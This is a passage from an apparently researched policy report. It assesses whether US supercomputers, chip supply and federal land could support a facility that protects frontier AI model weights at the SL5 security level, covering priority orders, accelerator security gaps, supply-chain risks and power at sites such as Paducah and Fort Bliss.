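That seems much too low. The same article gives El Capitan's speed on an AI benchmark as 16.7 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Lux's theoretical peaks are 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 with 4-bit numbers, so the published figures don't support a threefold difference. El Capitan's figure is also a measured speed, while Lux's are theoretical, and the benchmark solves a large set of equations rather than running a language model. El Capitan is probably worth somewhat less than 44,500 H100s for AI, but not ten times less. A developer would have to test its own model on the machine to find out how much less.

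Supercomputers also schedule work in a way that doesn't suit AI agents. A scientist typically submits a job, waits in a queue, and gets a block of nodes for some hours, whereas an agent needs a model that is loaded and ready to answer at any moment. Lux was designed for this and can run permanent services alongside queued jobs, but other users can't use the nodes set aside for those services. On an older machine, the operators might have to reorganise the whole schedule to do the same.

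The laboratories still buy some machines without accelerators, which add almost nothing to the capacity for running frontier models. Livermore's Lynx, which entered production in June 2026 to support nuclear weapons work, has 952 nodes built around ordinary Intel Xeon processors. It is still a sensible purchase for the laboratory, and a Livermore official quoted in *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL* (Jamison, 2026) says it will improve modeling, simulation and analysis.

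### Would these sites withstand an SL5 attacker?

Accreditation for secret data is weak evidence that a site could protect a frontier model at SL5. Officials accredit a system for a category of information, such as Secret/Restricted Data, while SL5 means protection against a particular class of attacker. Officials accept some risk in every system they approve, so they could correctly approve one that such an attacker would eventually breach.

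Several features that make the existing systems useful would also make them hard to defend at SL5. The NNSA wants its Amazon cloud to connect laboratories, factories and other sites so that staff can work together in real time, but the SL5 draft forbids direct links between enclaves. Scientists from three laboratories share Venado, and supercomputer users normally write and run their own programs, which the draft's enclave rules would forbid. A developer could ask for a separate section of the machine with stricter rules, but it would have even fewer accelerators.

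A security clearance doesn't eliminate the insider threat. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied a huge number of top-secret NSA documents in 2013. Model weights are much larger than documents, but a system administrator with access to them might also be able to disable the limits on outgoing data.

A classified site already has armed guards, vetted staff and counterintelligence officers, which a private campus would have to arrange. Upgrading such a site to SL5 might therefore be easier than upgrading an ordinary data center. But the best-protected sites have little spare computing, and machines such as Lux, which are easier to rent, have weaker protection.

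### What classification hides

The public figures leave out an unknown amount of computing. The NSA kept the data capacity of its Utah center secret in 2013, and the 65-megawatt figure is more than a decade old. Intelligence agencies may have other accelerators in their own buildings or in secret commercial clouds. Outsiders also can't see how heavily the classified machines are used, so they can't tell whether El Capitan has spare capacity.

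A hidden facility big enough for the small case is quite possible. It would draw 54 megawatts, less than the Utah center, and need 30,000 accelerators, a modest order for the AI industry. The middle case would be much harder to hide because it would draw 720 megawatts, about as much as Project Rainier. For the large case, the power lines, cooling plant and chip orders would almost certainly attract attention.

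## Could the government obtain enough chips?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI in July 2025, estimates that an all-out national project could complete a training run of about 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros.) That is about 500 times as much computing as the largest training run when the estimate was published, and about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The estimate assumes that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI computing and spends about as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did.

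They reach this figure in two ways. One starts with money:

- At its peak, Apollo took about 0.8% of US economic output, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume three years of such spending, with 80% going to hardware.
- In 2025, a dollar bought enough hardware for 22 billion 16-bit operations a second. They expect this to improve by 30% a year, so three years of purchases buy about four times as much computing as the first year alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). The total is 1.7e22 operations a second.
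- The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles that speed. The result is 1.2e29 FLOP.

The other method starts with the chips American companies would buy anyway. From Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI computing, Berg and Ho estimate that the country had $99 billion of usable AI hardware in 2025 and would add about $230 billion a year. Pooled, that would come to about 27 million H100 equivalents, which they say could perform 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. (With the assumptions of the first method, that many chips would manage about 1.8e29.)

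Both methods estimate the size of a single training run, with every chip working on one job for 100 days. An inference fleet operates all year, and its size depends on how many agents it has to run at once. The chip count is still useful as an upper limit. It is more than 13 times the 2 million H100 equivalents in the large demand case.

### The power figure

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which is too low for planning a site because they reduce the power to account for utilization. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, and they add 10% for cooling and other losses, which makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 38 gigawatts in all. They assume that newer chips become 40% more efficient each year, which would bring the total down to about 18.5 gigawatts. They then multiply by 0.4, the same utilization as in the training calculation,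 to get 7.4.

Utilization is the useful arithmetic a chip does as a share of its theoretical maximum. Power use doesn't fall in proportion to utilization, because a chip still draws a lot of electricity while it reads memory or waits for data. The site also has to be able to supply all the chips when they are busy at once.

OpenAI's actual power use supports the higher figure of 18.5 gigawatts, which implies an average of 690 watts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI's fleet used about 1,100 watts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025. If efficiency improved by 40% a year for two more years, new chips would use about 560 watts. A fleet of mixed ages could therefore plausibly average 690 watts, but not the 270 watts that 7.4 gigawatts implies.

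The correction undermines Berg and Ho's conclusion that power wouldn't hold the project back. They based that conclusion partly on the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that developers had already planned for 2027, and the higher figure is more than twice that.

### How many chips there are now

The supply of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would be about 14 million H100 equivalents.

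The five manufacturers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* together sold about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounted for nearly two thirds and Google for most of the rest. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues through 2026, manufacturers will have sold another 33 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year, with about 24 million going to the United States.

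The US stock would then have passed 27 million during the second half of 2026, more than a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected. Part of the difference is that they counted only Nvidia's chips. Shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total.

The table compares the three demand cases with these estimates. The costs use Berg and Ho's price for computing, updated to 2026 with a 30% improvement. At that price, an H100 equivalent costs about $35,000, including its share of the server.

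| Case | H100 equivalents | Share of US chips, end of 2025 | Share of US deliveries in 2026 | US deliveries needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | Half a day | $1 billion |
| Middle | 400,000 | 3% | 1.7% | 6 days | $14 billion |
| Large | 2 million | 14% | 8% | 1 month | $70 billion |

So the country has enough chips for any of the cases, and the middle case would barely affect the market. Even the large case may eventually seem ordinary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have 2 million chips and its hardware will cost $200 billion. Each of those chips would presumably be far faster than an H100.

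The costs are less certain than the quantities. Epoch AI said in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and a large government order would add to that demand. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of extra demand on prices. Memory could be a particular problem because every accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. The number of chips sold would already reflect a memory shortage, but the shortage could still make each chip more expensive than the table assumes.

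On the other hand, H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed, and newer chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. The part of the fleet that runs agents could therefore be smaller than the demand cases suggest, though the reduction would be less for the part that runs experiments.

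### Buying chips in the ordinary way

The government could order the chips and wait for delivery. This would be a normal purchase in the small case, since the Energy Department bought more accelerators for El Capitan than the small case requires.

A larger order would compete with big customers. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five companies account for about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress reports that the big American cloud companies face worsening backlogs for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It argues that manufacturers can't expand output quickly, so a chip made for one customer usually means one fewer for another. For example, it says the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China (more than half of the middle case) probably used capacity that could have served American buyers.

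The government can no longer outspend the AI industry as it could have a few years ago. Epoch AI says that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so even an Apollo-sized budget would be only about a quarter of the total. A national project that wanted most of the country's chips would have to take over privately owned ones as well as buy its own.

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar power, the AAA rating.

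A rated order is an ordinary purchase order with a priority code and a delivery date. The usual code is DO, and the higher one is DX, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI. A supplier that receives a rated order generally has to accept it and, if necessary, delay unrated orders to deliver on time. It must also put the rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The government pays the normal price, and the law protects the supplier from other customers' lawsuits over late deliveries.

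A rated order doesn't increase the supply of chips, and a supplier that can't meet the delivery date has to offer the earliest date it can meet. This hardly matters in the middle case, because Nvidia could fill the order by diverting about nine days of its American deliveries. The large case would take about a month and a half of those deliveries, and other customers would certainly notice.

The order must also serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly. Weapons laboratories would qualify easily, but a private company's research fleet would probably have to become part of an approved defence or energy program first. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years, so a developer planning for 2028 can't be sure the same powers will exist then.

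American priority ratings do not directly bind factories abroad. Nvidia is an American company and would have to send finished chips wherever a rated order required, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Harris and Harris calculated in 2025 that TSMC's factory in Arizona could make the processors for about 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. The processors would then need packaging, the step that joins them to their memory, and nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan.

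Priority orders would therefore help least in a war over Taiwan, when the government would most want them. Harris and Harris found that Intel could provide some relief by packaging about 3.5 million H100s a year, much of it in North America. In principle, that could supply the large case in about seven months if memory still arrived from South Korea. China would suffer too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply disruption as America's.

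### Taking over chips that companies already have

An AI company that moves its research into a secured building could avoid the queue by bringing the computing it already uses, but in most cases the chips belong to someone else. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. A government that took over OpenAI would get its contracts and researchers, but would need the cloud companies' cooperation to use the chips.

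By Epoch AI's median estimates, the middle case is about a third of the computing Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, or a quarter of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind, the next largest developer after OpenAI, was using about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The large case is more than any single developer had, so a project of that size would have needed to combine several developers' computing or take some from ordinary cloud customers. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have.

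Moving installed chips to the secured site makes little sense, because the new building would need power and cooling ready for that model of server, and the chips would sit idle during the move. New deliveries are a better source, since the United States probably received more AI computing capacity in 2026 than it had at the end of 2025. A cloud company could deliver its next shipment to the secured site and let the developer give up an equal amount of older capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI says that OpenAI rents mostly under long-term contracts, which the parties would have to renegotiate.

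Seizing chips would be legally difficult. Congress let the requisition powers in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, although Berg and Ho write that the government can requisition resources under the Act. The president can still use the Act to allocate scarce materials, services and facilities for national defence. He might be able to order a cloud company to reserve computing for the government, though the company could challenge the order in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. If the government did take property, it would have to pay for it.

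None of this may be necessary for a private campus hardened with government help, because the developer and its cloud provider already have the chips or a place in the queue for them.

### Chips that can protect a model

The government would need enough chips of the right kind, and the chips on sale fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5.

An accelerator normally trusts the server it sits in, called the host. An attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The draft standard therefore wants the accelerator to defend itself, even against its own server. It should:

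- have an identity that the manufacturer builds into the hardware, and keep its cryptographic keys where the host can't reach them;
- refuse to let the host read protected memory, whatever privileges the host has;
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators;
- run only signed code, and prove to other machines that it is doing so;
- detect physical tampering, and perhaps erase its secrets in response.

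Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps. The chips rely on a protected area inside the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so they don't fully control their own defences. Security on commercial chips also isn't designed to withstand physical attacks.

On current chips, an attacker might also combine permitted operations to do something forbidden. Copying a block of memory and sending a result to the host may each be harmless, but repeating them in the right order could leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a developer could allow only "fused kernels", larger programs that combine many operations, and check each one for leaks. This needs no help from Nvidia, so it would work on existing chips. But researchers constantly write new kernels to make models faster, and each would need to be checked.

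Designing the full set of features into a chip takes years. The design of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was almost certainly final when the draft standard came out, because the chips began shipping only a few months later. Harris and Harris had warned in 2025 that companies were finalising the accelerators for 2026 and beyond, and that secure ones wouldn't arrive in time without unprecedented government incentives. Thiergart and colleagues themselves list the availability of suitable chips as an open question. A facility that opens in 2028 will therefore probably have to use chips with some of these gaps.

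The government has limited power to change this. A priority order can get chips sooner but doesn't change their design. Manufacturers have more reason to listen to the few companies that provide half of Nvidia's revenue, so the quickest way to get better chips may be for those companies to ask for them. Google designs its own accelerators and develops frontier models, so it could add the features without persuading a supplier.

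These requirements cover only accelerators inside the weight enclaves, so the shortfall is smaller than it would be if they applied to the whole fleet. In the middle case, the enclaves would hold the 100,000 accelerators that run the agents, plus any that fine-tune or study the strongest model. The other 300,000 or so could be ordinary chips, although they would still need a secured building.

### What this means for installed chips

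Chips already in a data center can't gain these hardware features, but Harris and Harris recommend work on secure add-ons that might fit existing accelerators. These might provide some protection, but they are still a research project.

Guards, alarms and tamper-evident racks can make up for part of the difference, because they make it less important that a chip can't resist physical attack, at least by outsiders. They do much less against a vetted technician who turns out to be a spy, or against malicious software on the host. The gaps are also more serious for some designs than others. A facility that runs a small, fixed set of programs depends less on the accelerator's defences than one whose researchers change the software every day.

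Thiergart and colleagues also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip can prove what it is running and rejects unsigned code. An owner could run the same tests on installed chips, but current chips would fail some of them by design.

Sampling is much better at finding faulty designs than at finding sabotage. If an attacker had altered 40 chips in a fleet of 400,000, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The draft therefore also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, including X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. Chips that have spent a year in an ordinary data center would need more inspection than new ones, because many unvetted people may have had access to them.

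### Parts from China

A state could also tamper with parts other than the accelerator. Harris and Harris claim that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They say that generators, backup power supplies and copper cables also depend on Chinese manufacturing. The public evidence is again mostly anonymous interviews, and they link to a news article as evidence that back doors have been found in Chinese transformers.

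They also predict that China will quietly slow deliveries of such parts to American AI projects, and that buyers will blame the delays on high demand. This is plausible but almost impossible to check, because high demand would cause the same delays.

Harris and Harris's most specific warning is about baseboard management controllers, the remote-administration chips in each server. These keep working when the server is off and have privileged access to its hardware. They report that ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of these controllers, and that every Nvidia DGX server contains them. They argue that ASPEED would be an attractive target for China, but cite no evidence that China has compromised it. The risk is a good reason to want a second supplier. The controller may also be easier to secure than the accelerators, because it is a separate module in recent Blackwell systems. A secured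 site might be able to replace it once someone makes a trustworthy alternative.

A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. No facility that opens this decade could meet that standard. A more realistic plan is to buy the parts that would be most dangerous if compromised from trusted suppliers, inspect them, and design the site so that a single compromised transformer or controller can't disable it or expose the model weights.

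### Replacing the fleet

The government would have to keep obtaining chips after the facility opened. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years. If each chip lasts four years, the facility would need 100,000 replacements a year in the middle case and 500,000 in the large case. Every delivery would give an attacker another chance to tamper with the hardware. Harris and Harris note that power and cooling equipment also needs constant replacement.

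Chips may become uncompetitive before they wear out. At Berg and Ho's rate of improvement, new chips would do nearly four times as much computing with the same power after four years. A secured site that kept its original hardware would fall far behind commercial campuses.

Replacing chips could also improve security at an existing site. A developer could open the site with today's chips, restrict what they run, and install the first accelerators with the full set of SL5 features in the weight enclaves. The older chips could then run experiments outside the enclaves. The developer would have to agree on the features with the manufacturer years before the replacements are due, and design the racks, power and cooling to accept hardware that doesn't exist yet.

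## Could federal sites supply enough power?

Three campuses planned for federal land would together draw 5.8 gigawatts when complete, well above the 3.6 gigawatts of the large demand case. But none was operating in December 2026, and there seem to have been no reports of a signed final lease for any of them. The earliest promised opening is in late 2027, for about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas.

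The table shows where each project stands. A dash means that nobody has announced a figure.

| Site | Developer | Data center | Power source | First operation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy Department) | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | 2028 | Partnership announced, final documents outstanding |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy Department) | Amentum and partners | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas first and nuclear later | – | Negotiating a phased lease |
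| Idaho National Laboratory (Energy Department) | None announced | – | – | – | First proposals were due November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy Department) | None announced | – | – | – | Proposals were due December 2025 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 3 GW | Probably gas | Late 2027 (about 100 MW) | Exclusive negotiations |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | – | – | Fiscal year 2029 | Exclusive negotiations |
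| Nine more Army bases | None yet | – | Developers must build their own | – | Proposals due January 2027 |
| Eight Air Force and Space Force bases | None announced | – | – | – | Mostly at the bidding stage |

### The Energy Department's sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites that might hold AI data centers and power plants. That July it chose four to offer to private developers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the department's announcement that this would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project", but private companies were to pay for and run everything.

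The department had plenty of land, with about 44,000 acres available in Idaho and 3,103 at Savannah River (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*, 2025). The developer would have to build, operate and dismantle the data center, and arrange its own grid connection. In Idaho the project also had to be viable without direct government funding, though applicants could discuss supplying computing or power under a service agreement (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, 2025).

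Paducah looks furthest along. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop the campus and NextEra to build the power plant and batteries, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The computers would get a little over 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts. The Energy Mag's *NextEra, Brookfield Plan $100B AI Data Center at Former Kentucky Nuclear Site* (2026) reports that the companies expect to start operations in 2028 and finish by 2032, a year later than the department's date.

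Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports that the department and the companies said they had signed a partnership, but Brookfield describes the project as still subject to negotiation and the signing of definitive documents, so it is unclear what has been signed. Kentucky's utility regulator also has to approve the power supply agreement, and the developers had not decided where to build the power plant.

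At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease. *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (NNSA, 2026) states that the selection is not a final lease award and gives no opening date. In December 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still described the site as a future home for data centers.

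No developer seems to have been announced for Idaho or Oak Ridge. In March 2026 the department announced a project beyond its four sites, at the former enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. The project is similar to the one at Paducah, also a former enrichment plant, and is not included in the 5.8-gigawatt total.

### Army and Air Force bases

The Army leases out land that it isn't using but wants to keep. In March 2026 it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, the developers would pay all the costs and give the Army access to computing power in exchange for the land.

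WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026) reports that the Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027 and a 3-gigawatt complex by 2029. El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generation in its entire system. When the Army described the plan in April 2026, it had not decided who would build the power plant or whether the campus would connect to the grid.

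The reported budget is too small for a campus that size. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese news article by 李 that relays a Financial Times report, puts the investment at about $2 billion for each of the two Army projects. Brookfield expects to spend 30% of Paducah's $100 billion on construction and power, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $2 billion would build about 120 megawatts, even if none of it went to chips. That would cover Fort Bliss's first phase but not the other 2.9 gigawatts.

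In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. Each proposal must include a power plant, but a data center is optional. If the grid fails, the site must restore power within an hour and keep it on for at least 14 days.

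The Air Force offered land at five bases in 2025, from California to New Jersey, and later added three sites in Alaska. Most were still at the bidding or evaluation stage when 李 described them, so planners can't yet count on them for power.

### Would the lease make a campus secure?

The announced terms contain no security requirement close to SL5. The Energy Department said it would judge proposals on their technology, finances and plans for permits. At Savannah River, any agreement must also pass "safety and security evaluations", but these could be intended as much to protect the nuclear site from risks the tenant brings as to guard the tenant against spies.

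EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) reports that the developer would handle security, financing, construction and maintenance at the nine Army bases. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the Army would have its own, more secure portion. An AI developer might negotiate for a similar portion, but it would have to specify the protection and probably pay for it.

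In July 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on federal land, and with it the order's security requirements for AI companies.

A military base has a guarded perimeter and soldiers who can respond to an armed attack, which few private campuses could repel. Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* cites a Guardian report that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a guarded perimeter wouldn't stop a hacker, a bribed technician or a compromised chip, so a data center on federal land could still be far below SL5. The draft SL5 standard also recommends distance from public areas, and one of the areas the Army considered at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses.

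Only Paducah's backers have said clearly that they want frontier AI companies as tenants. Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the data center should host computation from "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies". WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that Brookfield was still talking to possible users in July 2026. At Savannah River, Amentum's partner DC BLOX, a commercial data center company, named no AI developer in its announcement. OpenAI is planning large private campuses near Savannah and El Paso, so it can apparently find sites in these regions without a federal lease.

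The government could still make SL5 construction a condition of the unsigned leases. It would have to act soon at Paducah, because a building that opens in 2028 needs a finished design well before then, and shielding is very hard to add later. Brookfield has little reason to include shielding unless a tenant asks for it.

### What delays the power

A new campus faces delays from grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, permits and nuclear construction. Federal ownership helps most with permits.

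Before a utility connects a very large customer, it must check that its lines and power plants can handle the load, and it often has to build more. Connection requests take four to seven years in key regions such as Virginia, according to RAND findings in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The Energy Department left grid connection to the developers.

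Some old federal sites already have the necessary transmission lines. Paducah used enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium, and Brookfield says the leftover transmission capacity will significantly shorten the time needed to begin work. Closed aluminium smelters and coal plants could also have leftover capacity, so this advantage isn't specific to federally owned sites.

**Gas turbines.** A developer that generates its own electricity can avoid much of the wait for the grid, but must then wait for generating equipment. Georgia Power expects the first of its new turbines at Plant McIntosh, eight miles from OpenAI's planned campus near Savannah, to start running between 2029 and 2031. The Savannah River Site will have to compete with its neighbours for equipment. Van Brimmer counts 12 data center projects in the river basin, with a combined demand of about 6,325 megawatts.

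Developers near El Paso are using smaller equipment. The local utility plans to supply Meta's data center from a 366-megawatt plant with more than 800 small gas generators, and Oracle wants 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for the campus it is building with OpenAI. Small generators and fuel cells may arrive sooner than large turbines, but meeting the middle demand case would take about 1,600 generators of the size Meta's plant will use. Federal ownership of a site doesn't make any of this equipment available sooner. A government priority order might, but it would delay another customer's delivery, as it would with chips.

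A campus needs large power transformers whether it buys electricity or generates it. Manufacturers build them to order, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. A secured facility might wait longer, because it would want to avoid Chinese components and so would have fewer suppliers. Federal ownership helps only if the site has transformers that still work. Paducah's enrichment plant closed in 2013, so the developers may have to replace some of its equipment.

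**Permits.** Local zoning rules generally don't apply to land the federal government owns, which matters more as opposition to data centers grows. An August 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania found that about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Local opposition had delayed or stopped nearly $64 billion in projects, according to a Data Center Watch tally cited by Task & Purpose. President Trump's July 2025 order also told federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts.

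But leasing federal land is a federal decision, which normally requires an environmental review that a purely private project might not need. State regulators remain involved too, as at Paducah. A large plume of contaminated groundwater there still has to be treated, and the department expects the cleanup to continue until 2065, so builders will have to work around the cleanup. The Army rates the water risk in the area around Fort Bliss as "extremely high". Officials promise that the data center there will be "water neutral", though it isn't clear how.

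Cooling systems that recirculate water reduce the problem, but Van Brimmer notes that they use more electricity. A site chosen for its cheap land could therefore need a larger power plant.

Savannah River's plan to start with gas and move to nuclear is sensible because the nuclear part will take much longer. The newest reactor at Georgia's Plant Vogtle, just across the river, was completed in 2024, about seven years late.

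Small reactors may eventually be quicker, but the first ones are tiny. Idaho National Laboratory's planned MARVEL reactor will produce up to 20 kilowatts of electricity, enough for about 11 H100s. Amazon has proposed connecting it to a small modular data center. In December 2026 the Energy Department said it would move forward with Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as possible hosts for new nuclear campuses (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*), a list that does not include Idaho.

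Federal ownership could shorten licensing, since the department can authorise test reactors itself, but building a reactor and obtaining its fuel would still take time. New reactors are therefore unlikely to supply much of a secured fleet's power before the 2030s.

### Which sites have the best prospects?

The Energy Department may not have chosen its best sites for power. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 17 of the department's sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. The comparison looks ahead to 2030 and covers energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, the environment, and local government and community issues.

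Most of the sites showed moderate potential. The highest-ranked were OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas and two federal sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Pantex assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and the Kansas City plant makes their non-nuclear parts. Both federal sites were on the list of 16 but not among the four.

These two sites look attractive for a secured facility because they already have guards and workers with security clearances. But RAND ranked sites on power and siting, so its ranking doesn't show that either could protect a frontier model. The government might also have good reasons to keep thousands of construction workers away from a nuclear weapons plant.

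RAND concludes that reusing existing infrastructure is key to supplying AI with power. Its *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, a response to an Energy Department request for information, identifies the Rockport power plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site and estimates that it could have 4.2 gigawatts of dependable capacity by 2030. That would exceed the large demand case, although the power would go to the grid rather than to one data center. The paper places Portsmouth, the federal site in Ohio, only in the medium category. Rockport is not a federal site, so a developer that mainly needs electricity might do better to harden a private campus near a large power plant.

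### Splitting the fleet

Inference is easier to power than training because copies of the model can run at separate sites. Training is harder to divide. RAND findings reported by TweakTown suggest that a single training run could require up to 1 gigawatt in one location by 2028, unless developers learn to spread the work across sites.

The middle case needs 720 megawatts. A developer could divide that among three sites of 240 megawatts or seven of about 100. The grid can supply loads of either size in far more places than it can supply a gigawatt, and each site could start work as soon as it was ready.

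Small private sites can also be built quickly. Giga Energy broke ground on a 60-megawatt data center in Texas in July 2026 and expects it to be ready in spring 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center* (2026). A site that size could meet the power needs of the small demand case. But it is an ordinary commercial building, and the dates exclude the time spent finding land and electricity.

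The agents' experiments are harder to split across sites. If long-distance links prove too risky, each site will need its own experiment compute. In the middle case, each of three equal sites would have about 33,000 accelerators for agents and 100,000 for experiments. That is enough for many small tests, but an experiment that needed 200,000 accelerators at once couldn't run at any of them. With seven sites, each would have only about 43,000 for experiments.

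More sites also mean more places to guard, and a thief has to succeed at only one. For example, if each site had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 6% with three sites and 13% with seven. The real increase might be smaller, because a flaw in software that every site uses could expose the weights regardless of the number of sites. But the risks from local staff, deliveries and repairs would grow with each site.

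On the other hand, using several sites protects better against sabotage. An attack that destroyed the transformers at one of three equal sites would leave two thirds of the agents running, whereas the same attack on a single campus could stop all of them for months. A developer should therefore prefer a few large sites if it worries most about theft, but it has good reason to accept more sites if it worries most about interruption.

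Splitting the computing across sites helps most in the middle case, because the small case fits into one building and the large case would need 12 sites of 300 megawatts, each with its own guards, shielded halls and power supply.

### Is there enough for each demand case?

The table shows how much of each demand case the planned campuses could power at 1.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, if one developer had a whole campus to itself.

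| Campus | Planned power | Small case (54 MW) | Middle case (720 MW) | Large case (3.6 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, first phase | 100 MW | 185% | 14% | 3% |
| Savannah River | 1 GW | 1,850% | 140% | 28% |
| Paducah | 1.8 GW | 3,300% | 250% | 50% |
| Fort Bliss, complete | 3 GW | 5,600% | 420% | 83% |

A lack of power shouldn't rule out the small case. It needs 54 megawatts, a little over half of Fort Bliss's first phase, and many existing grid connections could supply that much if the Fort Bliss project falls through.

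The middle case is also realistic, but probably not in 2028. If Paducah's capacity grows evenly between its first operations and its completion, it will pass the required 720 megawatts between mid-2029 and late 2030. Newer chips would lower the requirement to 440 megawatts, which Paducah could reach some months earlier. The developer would also need first claim on that capacity, and Brookfield may prefer to sign several tenants.

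None of the three campuses could supply the large case alone if each H100 equivalent used 1.8 kilowatts, though more efficient chips might change that by the time Paducah is finished. About $70 billion of Paducah's budget is for equipment, which at 2026 prices would buy roughly the 2 million H100 equivalents in the large case. The site's 1.8 gigawatts could power them if each used no more than 900 watts, including facility overhead. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 1,100 watts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025, so chips bought near the end of the decade could well use 900 or less.

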